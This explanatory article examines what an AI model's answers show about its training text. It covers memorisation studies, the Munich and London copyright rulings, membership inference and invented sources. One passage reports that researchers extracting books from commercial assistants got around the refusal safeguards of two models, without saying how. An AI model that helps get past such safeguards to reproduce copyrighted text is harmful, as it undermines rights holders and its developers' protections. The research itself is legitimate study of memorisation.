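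The figures describe assistants from 2025 and may be too high for current ones. The trade press was still quoting them in July 2026, though, for instance in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Links let readers catch such errors, but only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to them (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*).

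## What a wrong answer proves about the training text

People often reason backwards from a model's answer to its training text. If a chatbot credits a novel to the wrong author, the novelist may conclude that the developer never used the book. A publisher who recognises details from an article in a chatbot's answer may conclude that the developer did use it. Such arguments also turn up in lawsuits, because most companies keep their training text secret. Four of these arguments are common.

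| What someone observes | What they conclude | What the conclusion assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The model names the wrong author. | The work was not in the training text. | A model trained on a work can name its author. |
| The model contradicts a text. | Its parameters hold no copy of that text. | A model with a copy would use it to answer. |
| The model gets the details right. | It trained on that document. | The details appear nowhere else, and nobody could guess them. |
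| The model says where it learned something. | It learned it there. | The model keeps a record of its sources. |

None of these assumptions holds in general, though a more careful version of each argument can work.

### When the model names the wrong author

A wrong answer about who wrote a work shows that the work was absent from the training text only if two assumptions hold. The first is that training on the work teaches the model the author's name, which fails if developers delete the author line before training. The second is that a model that has learned the name will give it when asked. The invented biographies are a clear counterexample to this, because Allen-Zhu and Li's models could recite them but failed most questions about them.

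A wrong answer may still be evidence, and how strong it is depends on how often the model would be wrong anyway. Suppose someone starts out thinking a work is equally likely to be in the training text or absent from it. The error rates below are invented.

| Work | Wrong if the text includes it | Wrong if the text lacks it | Chance that it is absent, after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little-cited paper | 95% | 99% | 51% |
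| Famous novel | 1% | 90% | 99% |

The wrong answer about the paper barely changes the chance that the paper is missing from the training text. The wrong answer about the novel would make its absence very likely if absence and presence started out equally likely, but hardly any large collection of English text lacks a famous novel. If the starting chance of absence is one in a thousand, a wrong answer raises it to only 8%. Failed recall or a stronger association with another writer is then a more likely explanation than the novel's absence.

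A better argument would combine several failures that a model trained on the book would rarely show. The model might be unable to continue the book's sentences, answer questions when given the surrounding passage, or pick the author from a list of similar writers. The researcher must also show that the model passes these tests for equally famous books that its training text certainly contains. Even then, the developer's own files are much better evidence. When Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, eligibility depended on a list of downloaded titles, not on Claude's answers about them.

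### Whole books inside a model

When a model names the wrong author for a book, that doesn't prove it holds no copy of the book, even though a person with the book open at the title page would hardly make the same mistake. Research on verbatim memorisation, a model's ability to reproduce a passage of its training text word for word, shows why.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 open models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta used in training its Llama models. The researchers took a 100-token passage starting at every tenth character of each book, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and multiplied the probabilities of the next 50 to get the probability that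 the model would continue with exactly those tokens.

They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%. This is a demanding cut-off, because a model that gave every correct token a probability of 90% would reproduce all 50 only 0.5% of the time. For a whole book, they calculated coverage, the share of its characters that fall inside at least one extracted continuation. The table uses stricter cut-offs than 0.1%.

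| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% or more | At 10% or more | At 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1, 65 billion parameters | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia, 12 billion parameters | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
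| | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The larger Llama 3.1 model had also memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. It generated an almost perfect copy of the first *Harry Potter* book from only the first few words of the first chapter. Such books are exceptions, and an average over many books hides them. Most of the 200 books had coverage below 2% in this model, even at the 0.1% cut-off, and it had memorised only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3.

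To check that the models were not composing the right words by chance, Cooper and colleagues ran the same test on four books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training had ended. In the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, the only passages above the cut-off were the copyright notice and popular quotations. The most probable of the remaining passages had a probability of about one in ten quadrillion. This is very good evidence that high probabilities for long, distinctive passages come from memorisation.

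Commercial assistants have safeguards against reciting books, but Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, still recovered long passages from four of them. They measured how much of each book a model reproduced in long, nearly word-for-word stretches. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the best results were 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The researchers had to get around safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1, but not in the other two. They used different settings for each model, so the figures can't be used to rank the models by risk. They also tried eleven books still in copyright, and most attempts recovered 10% or less of the book. All four models date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence about safeguards in newer ones.

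### How a model can recite a passage and misname its author

Reciting a passage and naming its author are separate predictions, and a model can be good at either one and bad at the other. When a model recites, its context contains the preceding words of the passage, which make the next word more probable. If every token has a probability of 99%, the model completes a 50-token passage 61% of the time. A question about the author supplies different words, such as a title or a quoted line, and the model might give the right name a probability of only 30%.

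Training can easily produce this combination. Developers cut a novel into many training sequences, and most of these teach the model to continue the story without linking it to the author. Websites that copy a famous passage may leave out the author's name or give a wrong one. A book may also quote someone else, which links the passage to two people.

Naming the wrong author is therefore almost no evidence that a model lacks a stored copy of a book. A better test is to try to extract the text itself. If careful attempts fail on one book but succeed on others, the model probably holds no easily recoverable copy of that book. For example, *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta, is in Books3, but very little of its text could be recovered from any model tested. A developer can therefore train a model on a whole book without the model retaining much of its wording. However,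 Cooper and colleagues describe their measurements as a lower limit, and supplying more of the preceding text often revealed more memorised passages. A failed extraction therefore shows that a particular method did not work, but does not prove that no copy exists.

### The Munich and London rulings

Within a week of each other in November 2025, judges in Munich and London reached opposite conclusions about whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on.

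| | Munich, 11 November 2025 | London, 4 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant | GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters | Getty Images, a picture agency |
| Defendant | OpenAI | Stability AI |
| Models | GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which generate text | Stable Diffusion, which generates images |
| Works | Lyrics by nine German authors | Photographs |
| Did the model itself contain infringing copies? | Yes | No |
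| Later stage | Under appeal in January 2026 | Before the Court of Appeal in November 2026 |

MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* explains that, under the theory behind the Munich ruling, a model can itself be a reproduction if it can regenerate protected content on request. The court treated the parameters as a reproduction "in any form", according to Mondaq's *AI training meets copyright law*, so it did not matter that the model stored the lyrics as probabilities. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the court also relied on evidence that the probabilities of the memorised tokens were often close to 100%.

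OpenAI argued that European law allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The court replied that keeping a song in the finished model does not serve that analysis. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) interprets the ruling narrowly and concludes that developers may still train on protected works if the model does not memorise them.

In the London case, Getty dropped its claim about the training itself because it could not show that any training took place in Britain. It argued instead that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy because making it had involved copying Getty's photographs. The judge held that a model which does not store the works is not a copy of them, however its developers made it. The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the Munich court had examples of recited lyrics, while Getty's argument did not depend on showing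 that photographs remained in the model. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* describes the agency's appeal against the London ruling.

Critics of the Munich court object to how it inferred from the output what the model had stored. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* criticizes the court for accepting "curated screenshots" as sufficient proof that the songs were stored. Selection is a serious problem for estimating how often a model recites lyrics, but less of one for showing that it can, since one long, exact recitation is hard to explain without a stored copy.

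The same court spelled out this reasoning in July 2026, when it ordered the song-generation company Suno to pay damages, according to Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026). A composer could set the same lyrics to entirely different music, so the court reasoned that if Suno's output had the original melody, the melody must have come from the model. Suno replied that GEMA had provoked the outputs. The judges disagreed, because repeating an identical request doesn't change the model's probabilities. Conventus Law reports that one output per work was enough once the court had ruled out chance and steering. The court also compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which stores a work imperfectly, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). Ted Chiang had made the same comparison, which fits a memorised song better than a whole model.

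No American court has yet decided whether a model is a copy. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, predict that American courts will find a copy only where someone can extract the work straightforwardly. By that test, Llama 3.1 would contain *Harry Potter* but not *Sandman Slim*. They think this is the most likely result under current law but find it unsatisfying as policy. Lemley previously represented several AI companies in copyright cases, although he had no clients by July 2026.

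None of these tests measures whether the model can name the songwriter or the novelist, so a company could not defend itself by showing that its model credits a recited lyric to the wrong person.

### When the model gets the details right

A publisher that finds its own facts in a chatbot's answer may suspect that the developer trained on its articles. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, made this claim against Google after the chatbot now called Gemini answered questions using material from the company's articles. The case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, where Advocate General Szpunar, a legal adviser to the judges, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. He found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained its models on the articles (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). The chatbot had presumably retrieved them from the web when it answered.

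The Advocate General therefore advised the Court of Justice of the European Union not to answer the questions about training (*Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). His opinion does not bind the judges. In May 2025, a commentator made a similar point in Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?*, calling the link between the facts of the case and AI training "spurious at best".

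Even without search, accurate details may come from another document. Cooper and colleagues tested Microsoft's Phi 4 model on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Microsoft had not trained Phi 4 on whole copyrighted books, but the model could still reproduce four short stretches of this one. They were famous quotations that Coates had included, among them passages from the King James Bible and a line from Barack Obama's 2004 convention speech. Phi 4 had almost certainly learned them from other sources. Someone who tested only those stretches would have concluded that Phi 4 had been trained on Coates's book.

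### Testing whether a document was in the training text

Membership inference is a more systematic version of the publisher's argument. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) defines the task as deciding whether a document $x$ was in the training text. A test computes a score $f(x)$ for the document and classifies it as part of the training text if the score reaches a chosen threshold.

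The simplest score uses the model's loss, since a model usually predicts text better if it has trained on it. But a model also predicts clichés and simple sentences well without having trained on the document that contains them. A common correction subtracts a second model's loss on the same text, which shows how easy the text is to predict in general. If both models predict a passage equally well, the passage is probably easy to predict.

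These tests work poorly on a single document. In 2024, Duan and others tried several on Pythia models, whose training text is public, and found that most barely did better than guessing. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes such weakness to larger training sets and fewer passes through them, which leave less trace of any one text. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) mentions another difficulty, which is that documents inside and outside the training text overlap. A news article that the developer left out may share most of its sentences with one the developer used.

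In some tests that seemed to detect whether a document was in the training text, the documents that weren't in it were newer than the ones that were. A program could separate the two groups by spotting recent names and dates, without consulting the model.

Combining scores from many documents makes it easier to tell whether a model was trained on them. Suppose that training on a text shifts its score by only a tenth of the normal variation (one standard deviation) between texts. With even starting odds, the best threshold gives the right answer 52% of the time for one text and 94% of the time for the average score of 1,000 independent texts. A newspaper can therefore test its large archive much more reliably than a researcher can test a single paper. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey, describes this kind of pooling as reliable and reports that tests work markedly better on text used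 in fine-tuning than on text used in pretraining.

A more basic objection appears in the title of a 2024 paper by Jie Zhang and others, "Membership inference attacks cannot prove that a model was trained on your data", which *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) cites. A positive result can count as proof only if we know how often the test would flag the same document if the model had never trained on it. Measuring this rate would require an otherwise identical model trained without that document, which outsiders do not have.

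Publishers can avoid this problem by preparing in advance. For example, a publisher could write 1,000 versions of a meaningless sentence, each with different random numbers, and print one chosen at random. A model that wasn't trained on the printed version would have a one in a thousand chance of giving it a higher probability than the other 999. If a later model did so, that would be strong evidence that the sentence was in its training text, though the sentence might have come from a site that copied the page. For documents already published, the best substitute is a long and distinctive passage that the model can reproduce and that a thorough search finds nowhere else.

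### When the model names its own source

A closed-book model can invent the source it cites as well as the rest of its answer. The New York Times alleged in its December 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft that a GPT model had cited a Times article of 10 January 2020 linking orange juice to a form of cancer. The newspaper had published no such article, so the model could not have learned the claim from it.

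The complaint also reproduced long passages of real Times articles that GPT-4 had output almost word for word. If both allegations are true, the company's models had memorised some Times articles and invented others. The newspaper could make both claims because an invented article doesn't show whether real ones are in the training text.

Getty's case involved a visual equivalent. Some early versions of Stable Diffusion put distorted Getty or iStock watermarks on images that neither agency had produced. The watermarks suggest that many training images had such marks, but they do not identify a source photograph for any one picture. The London judge found limited trademark infringement over the watermarks but rejected the claim that the model was a copy.

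A model's account of its source deserves more weight when something outside the model confirms it. If the assistant searched the web, a record of the pages it retrieved can show what was in the prompt. If it answered without searching, the document it names should exist, state the claim and appear in the training text. Showing that the model learned the claim from that document would also require evidence that the document influenced the model's answer. Few people who ask a commercial assistant for its source can check more than whether the document exists and states the claim.

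### Lawsuits and complaints about false statements

When a model falsely accuses a person of a crime or falsely credits a newspaper with a story, the person or newspaper does not usually have to show where the error came from. The output is harmful whether the training text contained the false claim, contradicted it or did not address it.

One option for newspapers is trademark law, which protects a name against uses that damage its reputation. The Times made a trademark claim about invented articles, and the Daily News and other papers made similar claims. In April 2025, a federal judge in New York allowed the Daily News group's trademark claims to proceed. According to Lemley and Cooper, the judge also refused, in the same ruling, to dismiss claims that the models' outputs were too similar to the newspapers' articles. The judge did not decide whether the newspapers were right on any of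 these claims. Lemley and Cooper report that more than a hundred copyright suits over generative AI were pending by late August 2026.

Defamation claims have been harder to win. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that a lawsuit accused him of embezzlement. The real lawsuit did not mention him. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had seen warnings about errors and had not believed the answer.

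European data-protection law instead requires organisations to keep personal data accurate. In April 2024, noyb, an Austrian privacy group, complained to the Austrian regulator on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said that it could block answers about the person but could not correct the date. This limitation is to be expected in a system that has no record to edit.

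In March 2025, noyb brought a second complaint, to the Norwegian regulator, on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had falsely described him as convicted of murdering two of his children, but had given the correct number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. These correct details are weaker evidence than they seem that the training text contained information about his family, because a model asked about a Norwegian man can name a large Norwegian city and a plausible family and sometimes be right. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT had begun to search the web for information about people and no longer repeated the story. This showed only that the prompt now contained better information, not that the parameters had changed.

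### When published errors return as training text

A model's made-up answer can become a real source for a later model. Suppose 20 documents say who first proposed an idea, and all of them name Baker. As in the earlier example, the model answers "Martin" 80% of the time anyway, because Martin wrote the popular book about the idea. If five writers each ask the model and publish its answer without checking, on average four will name Martin and one will name Baker. A later training text that includes their articles would then have 21 documents that name Baker and four that name Martin.

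The first model's answer diverged from its training text. If the later model also answers "Martin", its answer agrees with 16% of the documents that address the point, so it is not a divergence under the strict rule and may instead be an imitative falsehood.

How far such an error spreads depends on how the model's error rate compares with that of its training text. If three of 20 documents named Martin and the model also gave him a probability of 15%, writers who copied sampled answers would on average leave his share unchanged. At temperature zero, the model would always answer "Baker", and articles that copied it would reduce Martin's share. His share would rise if the model favoured his name more than its training text did, as it does after overshadowing.

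False references are the clearest real case. Zhao and colleagues estimated that most of those in preprints survive into the published articles. Once a false reference is in a journal, other authors can copy it without using a model. A researcher who later searches the training text will find several apparently independent articles citing a paper that does not exist.

A correction can also put the error it corrects back into the training text. Kalai and colleagues print the three false titles that models gave for Kalai's dissertation, clearly marked as wrong. News reports denying the accusation against Holmen place his name next to the word "murder". Such documents could strengthen an association between the words even though they don't present the falsehood as true.

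Dates can help show whether a model invented an error or repeated it. A researcher can look for the earliest document that makes the false claim and compare its date with that of the latest text used to train the model, including in post-training. If the training text ends before that document appeared, the model cannot have copied the error from it or from any later one.
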